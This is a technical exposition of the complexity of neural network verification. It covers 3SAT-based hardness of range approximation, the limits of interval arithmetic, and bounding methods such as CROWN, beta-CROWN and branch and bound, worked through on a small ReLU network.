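The formula "X and not X" shows how the network treats fractional inputs. It is never true, but at x = 0.5 both X and its negation have the value 0.5. Writing each clause as three copies of its literal puts the formula in the three-literal form, with k = 2.

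At x = 0.5, all literals are below 0.6. Each t₁ value is at most −0.1, the sum in each clause is at most −0.3, and both clauses return −1 or less. The final gadget's input is at most −2, and its output is below ½ − δ.

At x = 0.9, the three copies of X give a sum of at least 1.5, so their clause returns between ¼ and ½. The negated literal is 0.1, and its clause returns −1 or less. The final gadget receives at most −½, so its output is again below ½ − δ.

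If t₁ had thresholds at 0.3 and 0.4 instead, it would accept both literals at x = 0.5, and the network would classify the formula as satisfiable. This cannot happen with thresholds at 0.6 and 0.7, because x and 1 − x are never both above 0.6.

The same construction shows that the minimum is hard to estimate. Subtracting the network's output from 1 gives a new network whose smallest output is 1 minus the original's largest. That minimum is therefore below ½ − δ if the formula is satisfiable and at least ½ + δ if it is not. Estimating it to within δ thus decides whether a formula is false under every assignment, which is a coNP-hard problem. Wang and colleagues instead use a separate construction to decide whether a formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or" is always true.

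For ReLU networks, one more neuron on top of Sälzer and Lange's network also proves the dichotomy. Let

R(x) = ReLU(y(x) − m/2 + 1).

Since y never exceeds m/2 on the unit cube, R lies between 0 and 1. If the formula is satisfiable, R reaches 1. If it is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables, y is at most m/2 − 1 everywhere, so R is 0 at every input. The extra neuron widens the gap between the two cases from one or two per cent of the range to the whole output scale. Deciding whether this network ever outputs anything but 0 is as hard as 3SAT.

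### Interval arithmetic on these networks

On the whole unit cube, interval arithmetic gives every literal in the network of Wang and colleagues the interval [0, 1], whether or not the literal is negated. The upper bound of t₁ is at least 0.5, so the upper bound is at least 1.5 for the sum for a clause and at least 1/(2k) for t₂. The k clauses together then have an upper bound of at least ½, and the final upper bound is above ½ + δ.

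Interval arithmetic gives the same two bounds for every formula with k clauses, satisfiable or not. For an unsatisfiable formula, the upper bound is more than 2δ too high. With δ = 0.49, the true maximum is at most 0.01, but the bound is above 0.99. This again happens because interval arithmetic loses the dependence between clauses that share a variable. For "X and not X", it computes the upper bound using x = 1 in one clause and x = 0 in the other.

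Cutting each input's interval at ½ fixes this, but it splits the cube into 2ᵐ pieces, one for each assignment. A literal that is false under an assignment stays at or below ½ throughout the corresponding piece. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every piece therefore has a clause whose three literals never exceed ½. Interval arithmetic gives this clause an upper bound of −1 or less, and the other clauses cannot offset it, so the upper bound for the piece is below ½ − δ. Interval arithmetic on all the pieces proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, but only by trying every assignment. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ pieces.

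Unless P = NP, every other polynomial-time method, existing or future, must also fail on some of these networks, and this includes DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation. But the networks in the proof come from logical formulas, so the hardness of 3SAT does not show that networks trained on images are as hard to bound.

### If the bounds must be sound

If a and b must be sound bounds, with a at most δ below l and b at most δ above u, the threshold on δ between the trivial and the hard case moves from ½ to 1.

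For δ ≥ 1, the interval [0, 1] is always sound and tight enough. For δ < 1, suppose some fast method always gave a sound upper bound at most δ above the maximum. Subtracting δ/2 from that bound would give an estimate within δ/2 of the maximum. Since δ/2 is less than ½, this estimate would decide 3SAT by the argument above.

When δ = 0.9 and the maximum is 0, the method may return any upper bound up to 0.9, so it only has to exclude the top tenth of the output scale. Even this is NP-hard, because a sound upper bound below 1 on the network R proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

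The same argument applies to proofs. Suppose every network R that is 0 everywhere had a short proof that its output stays below 0.9, in some format that a computer can check in polynomial time. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and coNP would be contained in NP. If coNP is not contained in NP, as most researchers believe, then for any such format there are networks that always output 0 but have no short proof that they stay below 0.9. Even a correctly guessed bound could therefore be hard to verify.

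### How much harder than NP?

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe range approximation as "strictly harder" than NP-complete problems, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. Even so, a fast algorithm for 3SAT would make it possible to approximate the range quickly by binary search.

If the inputs have finite precision and the network runs in polynomial time, the problem of deciding whether some input gives an output above c is in NP. With an oracle that answers any such question in one step, binary search can locate the maximum output. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, the first question is whether some output is above 0.5, and the answer narrows the maximum to an interval of length ½. Each further question halves the interval, so after q questions its length is 2^(-q) and its midpoint is within half that length of the maximum. The same procedure locates the minimum.

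For δ = 0.01, six questions for each end are enough, because the final interval has width 1/64 and its midpoint is off by at most half of that, about 0.008. In general, the two ends together take about 2·log₂(1/δ) questions. Sound bounds use the top of the final interval for the upper end and the bottom for the lower end, instead of the midpoints. This takes one more question for each end, or 14 in total for δ = 0.01. The assumption of finite precision is unnecessary for ReLU networks with rational weights, because Sälzer and Lange's proof of membership in NP covers all real inputs.

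A polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would therefore give one for range approximation. By the reduction, a polynomial-time algorithm for range approximation would also give one for 3SAT.

Wang and colleagues place the problem in Δ₂, which they define as the intersection of the classes Σ₂ and Π₂. A problem is in Σ₂ if a "yes" means that there is some u for which a quickly checkable condition on u and v holds for every v. For Π₂ the order is reversed, so for every u there must be some v that satisfies the condition. The statement that a network has the range [a, b] fits both forms. It means that some inputs x and y have outputs a and b, and that every input z has an output between a and b. The condition on z does not depend on x or y, so the two parts can come in either order.

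Textbooks usually use Δ₂ for a different class, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle. Every problem in the textbook class is also in the intersection of Σ₂ and Π₂, but nobody knows whether the two classes are equal. The binary search places range approximation in the version of the textbook class for problems with numerical answers. This is a more precise upper bound than the one in the paper, and for a fixed δ the number of oracle queries does not grow with the network.

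Range approximation is "strictly harder" than problems in NP only in the sense that a high maximum has a short certificate, while a low one in general does not. It therefore combines an NP question with a coNP question. A single yes-or-no problem that is both NP-hard and coNP-hard cannot belong to NP unless coNP is contained in NP. Even so, approximating the range takes only a few more queries to the same oracle than solving a problem in NP.

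### The distance to the nearest error

A verifier may also try to compute an input's minimum adversarial distortion, which is the size of the smallest change that gives the input a different label. A certified lower bound on this distance is a radius within which the network is proved robust. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that such a bound is hard to find even when it is allowed to be smaller than the true distance by a sizeable factor.

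The argument starts from the set cover problem, which is to cover n elements using as few sets as possible from a given collection. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the set with the most uncovered elements, uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For a thousand elements, ln n is about 6.9.

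The greedy algorithm gives an upper bound on the smallest number of sets, but a robustness certificate is a lower bound on a distance. Weng and colleagues therefore first show that the two kinds of bound are equally hard to compute to within a given factor. If a lower bound is too small by a factor of at most α, multiplying it by α gives an upper bound that is too large by a factor of at most α. A fast method for certifying distances to within the forbidden factor would therefore approximate set cover equally well.

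The theorem measures the change to an input as the sum of the changes to its coordinates. Under this norm, changing ten coordinates by the same amount is ten times as large a change as changing one, which resembles counting sets. Under the maximum norm, the two changes are the same size. The theorem's error is also a ratio of distances between inputs, whereas range approximation allows a fixed error in the output. For these reasons, as Wang and colleagues note, the theorem does not imply the dichotomy.

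When error is measured as a ratio instead of a difference, no tolerance is loose enough to make the problem trivial. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. For the network R, even an estimate within a factor of a thousand must be 0 if the maximum is 0 and positive if the maximum is 1, so it distinguishes the two cases.

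### Networks with few inputs

The reductions from 3SAT need one input for every variable, so they are little evidence that the range is hard to compute for a controller that reads five sensors. Computing the exact range is feasible for a ReLU network with few inputs and few layers. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that divides the input space, layer by layer, into regions on which the network is linear. Inside a region where all earlier layers are linear, each ReLU of the next layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries cut an m-dimensional input space into at most about nᵐ pieces. With h hidden layers of n ReLUs each, there are at most about nʰᵐ regions. A linear program then finds the largest output on each region.

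A single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs divides the input space into at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to about 2 × 10¹³ with ten. An algorithm with a running time such as 2ᵐ·S³, where m is the number of inputs and S is the length of the network's description, would still be exponential in m, but manageable for large networks with ten inputs. Problems with algorithms of this kind, in which the power of S does not depend on m, are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, even deciding whether the output is positive anywhere is not fixed-parameter tractable, including for networks with only one hidden layer.

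The proof starts from a graph problem. Each node has one of m colours, and the problem is to decide whether one can choose a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are connected by an edge. The network has one input per colour, regardless of the number of nodes, and the input's value selects a node by its number. A function with narrow peaks, built from three ReLUs per node, returns 1 if the input equals the number of a node of the right colour and 0 if it is at least 1/8 away from every such number.

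The network uses only the sum of two selected nodes' numbers to check whether they are connected, so different pairs must have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 are red, nodes 4 and 8 are blue, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. A second function then has a single peak, where the two inputs add up to 9. The network outputs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 at the input (1, 8) and 2 at (2, 4). Fractional inputs cannot make unconnected nodes count as connected. If both inputs are less than 1/8 from their nodes' numbers, their sum is less than 1/4 from the correct total, too far from any other peak to matter.

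With m colours, there are m node checks and m(m − 1)/2 edge checks, for a total of T. The largest output is T if the desired set of nodes exists and at most T − 1 if it does not. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT with v variables in time 2ᵒ⁽ᵛ⁾, where o(v) is any function that grows more slowly than v. Under this assumption, no algorithm can solve the graph problem, or decide whether the output of such a network is ever positive, in time ρ(m)·Sᵒ⁽ᵐ⁾ for any function ρ. The exponent of S has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does in the region-by-region algorithm.

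One more ReLU extends this result to rough estimates. Subtracting T − 1 from the output and applying ReLU makes the maximum 1 if the desired nodes exist and 0 if they do not. After the inputs are rescaled to the unit cube, any δ-range approximation with δ < ½ distinguishes the two cases. For networks with two hidden layers, computing even a rough estimate of the range therefore takes time with an exponent proportional to the number of inputs.

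Some other properties of networks are hard to check, but the difficulty grows less severely with the dimension. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the dimension m. Froese and colleagues give the running time as (m + 1)ᵐ times a polynomial in the number of ReLUs.

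Depth can make up for a lack of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers may grow. A simple network suggests how one number can hold so much information. The function

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it twice gives two peaks, three times gives four, and twenty times gives more than half a million, with only 40 ReLUs. The position of x among the linear pieces can then encode twenty yes-or-no choices. A grid on [0, 1] would need about a million points to visit every piece, although the network has only one input. The Lipschitz constant is 2²⁰, which is why the earlier calculation for grids gives no better result here.

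## Why an accurate network cannot be cheaply converted into one with tight bounds

Suppose an accurate network N₀ has interval bounds that are too loose. Because N₀ is a continuous function, the existence theorems guarantee that some other network N is a δ-interval approximation of it. But Wang and colleagues point out that no efficient method can find N for every N₀, because a single run of interval arithmetic on N would then approximate the range of N₀, which is a hard problem.

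### The conversion argument

Consider networks that map the unit cube [0,1]ᵐ into [0, 1], and fix an error δ below ½. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that a polynomial-time method converts every such network N₀ into a δ-interval approximation N of N₀.
2. N cannot be larger than the method had time to write down, so interval arithmetic on N also takes polynomial time.
3. On the whole cube, the ends of N's interval bounds lie within δ of the smallest and largest outputs of N₀. They are therefore a δ-range approximation of N₀.
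4. A polynomial-time method for δ-range approximation would imply that P = NP.

Unless P = NP, no such conversion method exists.

Suppose we add a target function f to the argument, where N₀ is within ε of f at every input and N must be a δ-interval approximation of f. On every box, the endpoints of f's range and N₀'s range differ by at most ε, so N's bounds are within δ + ε of N₀'s range. The argument still works if δ + ε is below ½.

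Requiring N₀ to be accurate does not exclude any hard cases either, because every network perfectly matches the function it computes. Other knowledge about f can help a great deal. For example, if N₀ encodes an unsatisfiable formula and outputs 0 everywhere, anyone who knows this can use the constant 0 as N. But determining this from the weights of N₀ is as hard as solving 3SAT.

### What the conclusion depends on

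The argument rules out only a method that works for every N₀. A method that sometimes fails can still be useful, and its failures are harmless if the user deploys N instead of N₀, because the interval bounds on N are sound however N was produced. A failed conversion leaves N either inaccurate on test data or with bounds too loose to prove the desired property, and the user can check for both. Most training methods make random choices, but these do not remove the obstacle. A randomised polynomial-time converter that succeeded with probability ⅔ on each network would give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT, which complexity theorists also consider very unlikely.

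The reduction from 3SAT also needs the number of inputs to grow. For a fixed number of inputs and hidden layers, the region-by-region algorithm finds the exact range of a ReLU network in polynomial time.

The definition of δ-interval approximation covers all boxes, but the argument uses only the whole cube, so requiring tight bounds only on the cube does not make the conversion easier. A small N is then guaranteed to exist, because clipping N₀'s output to its true range on the cube makes the bounds exact, and the only difficulty is finding that range.

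Finally, the argument assumes that the conversion itself must be fast. A user might accept a year of computation if every later query took a second, and the argument does not rule this out, provided that a single small N works for all boxes.

### Too little capacity or a failed optimizer

Baader and colleagues attribute any failure to find a certifiable network to too little capacity or an unsuccessful optimizer. This is logically correct, because either none of the networks under consideration is suitable or the search missed one that is.

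A larger network or a better optimizer may not solve the problem, although the two explanations suggest that either would. Wang and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time optimizer fails on some networks. This does not contradict Baader and colleagues, who leave the difficulty of finding the network to future work. Neither result explains why training fails on a particular collection of images.

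### Does a small network with tight bounds always exist?

The conversion argument shows that N can be hard to find, but not how large it must be. Wang and colleagues do not address this question, but changing the formula in their reduction shows that, under a standard assumption, some small networks have no small δ-interval approximation.

Take m variables and list every clause that contains three different ones. Each group of three variables gives eight clauses, so 100 variables give 1,293,600. Now add a selector variable Sⱼ for each clause Cⱼ, and let Φ be the formula that requires

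not Sⱼ or Cⱼ

for every j. If Sⱼ is true, the clause Cⱼ has to hold, and if Sⱼ is false, it does not matter. Setting the selectors therefore turns Φ into any desired 3SAT formula over the m variables.

Each requirement now has four literals, one too many for the reduction. If Cⱼ is "A or B or C", an auxiliary variable Yⱼ splits the requirement into two clauses:

(not Sⱼ or A or Yⱼ) and (not Yⱼ or B or C).

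Some value of Yⱼ makes both true exactly when the original requirement holds. The reduction then turns Φ into a network N_Φ. With 100 variables, N_Φ has about 2.6 million inputs and 10 million activation gadgets, so its size is large but polynomial in m.

Each 3SAT formula corresponds to a box in which the selector inputs are 1 for the clauses in the formula and 0 for the others, and all remaining inputs range over [0, 1]. As before, the largest output of N_Φ on this box is above ½ + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most ½ − δ if it is not. If N is a δ-interval approximation of N_Φ, its upper bound on the box is above ½ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. One fixed network would thus decide every 3SAT formula over m variables, with one run of interval arithmetic per formula.

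This run is fast only if its numbers are not too long. Assume that N is a ReLU network of polynomial size whose weights are binary fractions with polynomially many digits. Interval arithmetic only adds numbers, multiplies them by fixed weights and applies ReLU, so the intermediate results also have polynomially many digits. A Boolean circuit of polynomial size can therefore carry out the whole run. Without some limit on the number of digits, a single weight could encode an enormous table of answers.

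### Advice that depends only on the length of the question

The class P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve when given an advice string of polynomial length. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, and it may be arbitrarily hard to compute. Equivalently, these are the problems that have polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length. In the selector argument, the advice is the network N. If a small N existed for every m, 3SAT would be in P/poly, and so would every other problem in NP.

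This would not imply that P = NP, because finding the advice could still take too long. But Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that it would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level. The hierarchy contains Σ₂, Π₂ and similar classes that allow longer alternations of "there is" and "for every". After a collapse, Σ₂ and Π₂ would be equal and contain all the others. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011) report in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* that most researchers in the area consider this very unlikely. If the hierarchy does not collapse, some of the networks N_Φ have no small δ-interval approximation of the assumed kind.

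Researchers in knowledge compilation, including Kautz and Selman, had already studied a similar question in logic, namely whether long preprocessing of a fixed knowledge base can make all later queries fast. A complete table of answers would do this but is exponentially large, so Cadoli and colleagues require the preprocessed version to have polynomial size.

The formula Φ shows why this is difficult. For a given set of clauses, Φ as a knowledge base implies "the selectors of these clauses are not all true" exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses. A small preprocessed version of Φ that answered such queries quickly would again place NP in P/poly. Cadoli and colleagues report that inference in propositional logic remains among the hardest problems in coNP even after arbitrary preprocessing of the knowledge base. Converting N₀ is also knowledge compilation, with N₀ as the knowledge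 base and each box as a query.

### Circuits with unknown inputs

For Boolean circuits, a similar result holds without any unproved assumption. A wire can briefly carry a voltage that represents neither 0 nor 1, which engineers denote by a third value, u. A gate returns 0 or 1 if its known inputs determine its output, and u otherwise. For example, "0 AND u" is 0, but "1 AND u" is u. A circuit has a hazard if it returns u even though replacing the unknown inputs with any combination of 0s and 1s gives the same output.

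This three-valued evaluation matches interval arithmetic on a ReLU network that computes "not x" as 1 − x, "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1), and "x or y" as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). If each input is 0, 1 or the interval [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives a gate the interval [0, 1] exactly when the three-valued rules give it u.

Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues (2017), in *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits*, use the example of a multiplexer, which returns x if s = 0 and y if s = 1:

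(x and not s) or (y and s).

For x = y = 1 and unknown s, both bracketed terms are unknown, so the result is too. The corresponding ReLU network outputs 1 for every s in [0, 1], but its interval bounds are [0, 1]. Adding "or (x and y)" to the formula makes the bounds exact.

Huffman proved in 1957 that every Boolean function has a hazard-free circuit, but his construction can be exponentially large. Ikenmeyer and colleagues show that some functions of n² inputs have circuits of polynomial size, but every hazard-free circuit for them needs at least 2 to the power c·n^(1/3 − o(1)) gates, for some constant c > 0. These functions are monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Ikenmeyer and colleagues prove that the smallest hazard-free circuit for a monotone function is the same size as its smallest circuit without not-gates, which Tardos had already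 shown can be exponentially large.

Tardos's lower bound also applies to neural networks that compute in a fixed number format, such as 16-bit numbers. Let f be one of the monotone functions the bound covers. We can translate a small circuit for f into a ReLU network, subtract a steep penalty for fractional inputs from the network's output, and apply one more ReLU. This gives a polynomial-size network T that equals f at the corners of the unit cube. For any corner x, the largest output of T on the box of all points between 0 and x is f(x).

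Suppose N is a δ-interval approximation of T with δ below ½. Then the upper end of N's bounds on that box is above ½ exactly when f(x) = 1. Changing a coordinate of x from 0 to 1 enlarges the box, so every upper end inside N stays the same or rises, and every lower end stays the same or falls. If the format has V values, V yes-or-no statements of the form "this end is at least v" fully describe an upper end, and V of the form "this end is at most v" fully describe a lower end. AND and OR gates can compute these statements for each operation's result from the statements for its inputs. For example, a sum is at least v if, for some pair of values a and b whose rounded sum is at least v, the first term is at least a and the second is at least b.

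The number of gates per operation depends only on V. The resulting circuit for f has no not-gates and is larger than N by at most a constant factor, so N must be exponentially large. Yet the exact range of T on these boxes is [0, f(x)], which can be computed with one evaluation at x. The exponential size therefore comes from using interval arithmetic, not from the difficulty of finding the range.

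Removing hazards from a circuit takes fewer extra gates if only a few inputs are unknown. Ikenmeyer and colleagues convert any circuit with n inputs into one without hazards for up to k unknown inputs. The number of gates grows by a factor of about (en/k)²ᵏ, plus a term of order n^(2.71k). For n = 100 and k = 1 the factor is about 74,000, and the size remains polynomial for any fixed k. However, deciding whether a given circuit has a hazard with just one unknown input is NP-complete.

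### Training a second network to predict the bounds

One could also keep N₀ and train a second network P to predict its range over a box. P would take the box's 2m endpoints as inputs and return estimates of the lower and upper ends of that range. It could learn from boxes whose exact ranges a slower method has computed.

P may be accurate on every tested box and still give an interval that excludes a possible output of N₀ on an untested one. Widening its intervals by ε makes them sound only if its error is at most ε on every box. Proving this requires information about N₀'s range on all of the infinitely many boxes. The selector argument also applies to P, because it only requires a small network that returns an accurate upper end for each box. If P had polynomial size, weights of moderate length and an error below ½ on every box, NP would be in P/poly.

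A prediction can still save time by giving a verifier a bound to try to prove. The verifier must then prove that bound, which can be hard even when the bound is correct.

Researchers who reconstruct images from scans use a different kind of bounding network, called an interval neural network. It is a pair of networks, L and U, trained so that L(y) ≤ N₀(y) ≤ U(y) for every input y. One design guarantees these inequalities by putting an interval around each weight of N₀ and using interval arithmetic. Researchers use the gap between L(y) and U(y) as a measure of uncertainty about the reconstructed image.

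Both networks take a single point y as input, and N₀(y) is already easy to compute. Bounding N₀ over a box would require finding the smallest value of L and the largest value of U on that box, which means solving two new range problems.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

For some classes of training data, an optimal interval neural network with bounds L and U exists, but no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can compute it to within a certain fixed accuracy for every dataset in the class.

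The reason is that a computer can read only finitely many digits of a real number. If two training examples have different images but the same measurement y, the interval at y should cover both images. If the two measurements differ in any digit, however late, the best pair can fit each image separately with an interval of width zero. Even if P = NP, an algorithm that has found the first thousand digits equal cannot determine which case holds, and the correct answers in the two cases are far apart.

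Converting N₀ is different because a δ-interval approximation is always computable. Even an algorithm that can read the weights of N₀ only to finitely many digits can round them and apply the grid construction to the rounded network, because sufficiently small rounding errors barely change the outputs on a bounded domain. The obstacle is that the grid construction takes exponential time and produces a network of exponential size.

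### Conversions that remain possible

The grid construction may be a practical way to convert a controller with two or three inputs. If N₀ has a known Lipschitz constant L, its values at the cell centres determine, up to a small error, where it exceeds the height of each slice. The number of grid boxes grows roughly like (L/δ)²ᵐ, which is manageable for small m if L is moderate.

Some networks need no conversion because their interval bounds are already exact. This is true when all weights other than biases are non-negative and the activation function never decreases. Every neuron is then smallest when all inputs are at their lower limits and largest when all are at their upper limits, so the bounds equal the network's outputs at those two points.

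Conversion is also easy for boxes listed in advance. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to construct a provably robust network even from a robust one. This is true if the new network must have tight bounds on every box, but not for the finite set of inputs in their own robustness theorem.

Suppose that N₀ has two labels, with outputs above ½ meaning the first and outputs below ½ the second, and is robust with radius r at every input on the list. The boxes around inputs with different labels cannot overlap, so some g > 0 is small enough that any two of them are at least g apart in some coordinate. For each listed input x, let

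φₓ(z) = ReLU(1 − (1/g)·Σᵢ [ReLU(zᵢ − xᵢ − r) + ReLU(xᵢ − r − zᵢ)]).

Interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 for φₓ on the box around x, and exactly 0 on every listed box with the other label. We build a new network by adding K·φₓ to N₀ for every listed x with the first label and subtracting it for every listed x with the second. If K is large enough to outweigh N₀'s loose bounds on these boxes, interval arithmetic proves the new network robust at every listed input. The new network's decisions can differ from N₀'s only within distance g of the boxes, and g can be as small as desired.

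The additions take 2m + 1 ReLUs per input, or about 61 million for the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. For a fixed test set, this also answers the question of capacity that Baader and colleagues leave open. But the additions do nothing for images outside that set, and a classifier is useful only if it works on new images.

The networks in the hardness proofs encode logical formulas, and it is unknown how often networks trained on images or sensor data are similarly hard to convert. Users also rarely need a network that computes the same function as N₀, so certified training can search for any network that is accurate on the data and has tight bounds.

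## Tighter bounds for networks that are already trained

A verifier usually receives a trained network and has to bound its outputs without changing the function it computes. If interval arithmetic gives bounds that are too wide, the verifier can keep more information about how neurons depend on the inputs, divide the problem into easier cases, or do both, as the strongest current tools do.

### A small network

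Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], and it has no biases. With p = 2x₁ + x₂ and q = −3x₁ + 4x₂, it computes

a = ReLU(p), b = ReLU(q),
c = ReLU(4a − 2b), d = ReLU(2a + b),

and the output is −2c + d.

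Interval arithmetic gives [0, 7] for a, [0, 18] for b, [0, 28] for c and [0, 32] for d, so the output interval is [−56, 32]. The lower bound combines c = 28 with d = 0, but c = 28 requires a = 7 and d = 0 requires a = 0.

The true range is about [−33.0, 18.9]. Marzari and colleagues computed it with mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The program describes the output y with one extra variable s, which must be 0 or 1:

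y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ s·u, y ≤ z − (1 − s)·l.

These constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Such a ReLU is called unstable because its input can have either sign. A stable ReLU, such as d here, is linear on the whole box and needs no extra variable. The example has three unstable ReLUs, so there are at most eight combinations to search. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, no search is needed, and the constraints on y and z become the triangle relaxation.

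### Working backwards from the output

A linear program with a triangle for every unstable ReLU gives sound bounds, but solving it is slow for large networks. CROWN and DeepPoly use a cheaper method that keeps the triangle's upper line but only a single lower line:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The method starts from the formula for the output and replaces one layer at a time until only the inputs remain.

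For a lower bound on −2c + d, the verifier needs an upper line for c, because c has a negative weight. The input of c lies in [−36, 28], so the line is 0.4375(4a − 2b) + 15.75. Since d = 2a + b exactly, substitution gives

output ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5.

At this step the terms −3.5a and 2a partly cancel, which interval arithmetic would have missed. Next, a has a negative weight and needs its upper line, 7(p + 5)/12. The weight of b is positive, so b needs a lower line, and with α = 0 that line is 0. The result is

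output ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

This expression is smallest at the corner (2, 3), where it equals −42. The same procedure gives an upper bound of 24.3. The interval [−42, 24.3] is about 66 wide, compared with 88 for interval arithmetic and 52 for the true range.

### Better slopes and better intermediate intervals

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can search for the best α and stop at any time. α-CROWN searches by gradient steps. In the example, raising the lower slope for b from 0 to about 0.08 improves the lower bound from −42 to −40.7, while a slope of 1 would worsen it to −66. A slope of about 0.02 for c improves the upper bound to 23.9. Le and colleagues explain that the search takes more computation than a single calculation because each step repeats the backward pass.

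The lines also depend on the intervals for the hidden neurons. Bounding 4a − 2b with linear bounds instead of interval arithmetic lowers its upper bound from 28 to 24.5. The new upper line for c then raises the lower bound on the output to −36.75. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifiers often compute the hidden neurons' intervals only once, because a network can have thousands of these neurons for every output of interest.

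Linear bounds become looser as the input region grows. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, attribute this to more unstable neurons and wider gaps between the lines that bound them. They also study perturbations of limited Euclidean length, which form a ball instead of a box. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55.

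Semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimisation, handles such balls much better, but Chiu and colleagues say it takes too much computation beyond about ten thousand neurons. Linear methods can handle networks with millions of neurons. Chiu and colleagues combine the two by using semidefinite conditions to choose better linear bounds. On five networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, they report improvements in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

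### Bounding several neurons together

Better slopes cannot restore the lost relations between neurons. A verifier can recover some of them with a multi-neuron relaxation, by adding linear inequalities that involve several neurons at once. If ReLU(y) + ReLU(x − y) computes the larger of two numbers on the unit square, the triangle relaxation again gives an upper bound of 1.5. Adding the inequality

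ReLU(y) + ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1

makes the upper bound exact. The difficulty is finding useful inequalities cheaply, because the number of possible groups of neurons grows quickly.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds for only a few neurons and use adjustable single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose those few with heuristics that verifiers already use to decide where to divide a problem. On robustness questions for fully connected MNIST networks, their method solved 49% more cases than the standard version of the verifier Marabou and reduced running time by 17%.

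### Branch and bound

The lower bound of −36.75 is too weak to prove, for example, that the small network's output always exceeds −34. Branch and bound splits the problem at an unstable ReLU and bounds each half separately. If either half remains unproved, it splits that half again.

Splitting c first gives one case with 4a − 2b ≤ 0, in which c = 0 and the output equals d, so it is at least 0. In the other case c = 4a − 2b, and the output is −6a + 5b. The best linear bound there is still −36.75, so the verifier splits a. If p ≤ 0, then a = 0 and the output is 5b, which is never negative. If p ≥ 0, then a = p, and using the line b ≥ 0.3q gives

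output ≥ −6p + 1.5q = −16.5x₁ ≥ −33.

This completes the proof with five problems in total, counting the original one. The verifier never has to split b.

Splitting a first takes only three. For p ≤ 0, both a and c are 0, and the output is b. For p ≥ 0, using slope ½ in the lower bound on b gives 4a − 2b ≤ 4p − q = 11x₁ ≤ 22. With this tighter interval for the input of c, the linear lower bound on the output is already −33.

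The choice of neuron can therefore decide how long a proof takes. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose the neuron using the input where the current linear bound is lowest. In the first calculation above, that input is (2, 3), where the bound is −42 but the network's output is −12. Since −12 does not violate the property, the low bound must come from gaps in the relaxation, and the verifier should split a neuron with a large gap at that point.

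The neuron with the widest input interval does not always have the largest gap between its upper line and its actual output. Li and colleagues compare a neuron whose input ranges over [−2, 18] with one whose input ranges over [−4, 4]. If the suspicious point gives them inputs of 8 and 0, the upper line is 1 too high for the first neuron and 2 too high for the second. Splitting the second neuron removes the larger error, even though its interval is less than half as wide.

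### Using the split as a constraint

Fixing the sign of a neuron's input makes the neuron linear, but the bound may still include points where that input has the opposite sign. Suppose the verifier also splits b in the last case of the example. For q ≥ 0, the output is −6p + 5q = −27x₁ + 14x₂. Over the whole box, it falls to −68 at (2, −1), but q = −10 there, so that point is outside the half where q ≥ 0.

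β-CROWN corrects this by adding the split condition to the bound, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop*. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting βq can only lower the expression where q ≥ 0, so the result is still a sound lower bound. With β = 3.5 it becomes −16.5x₁, which gives −33 again. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes.

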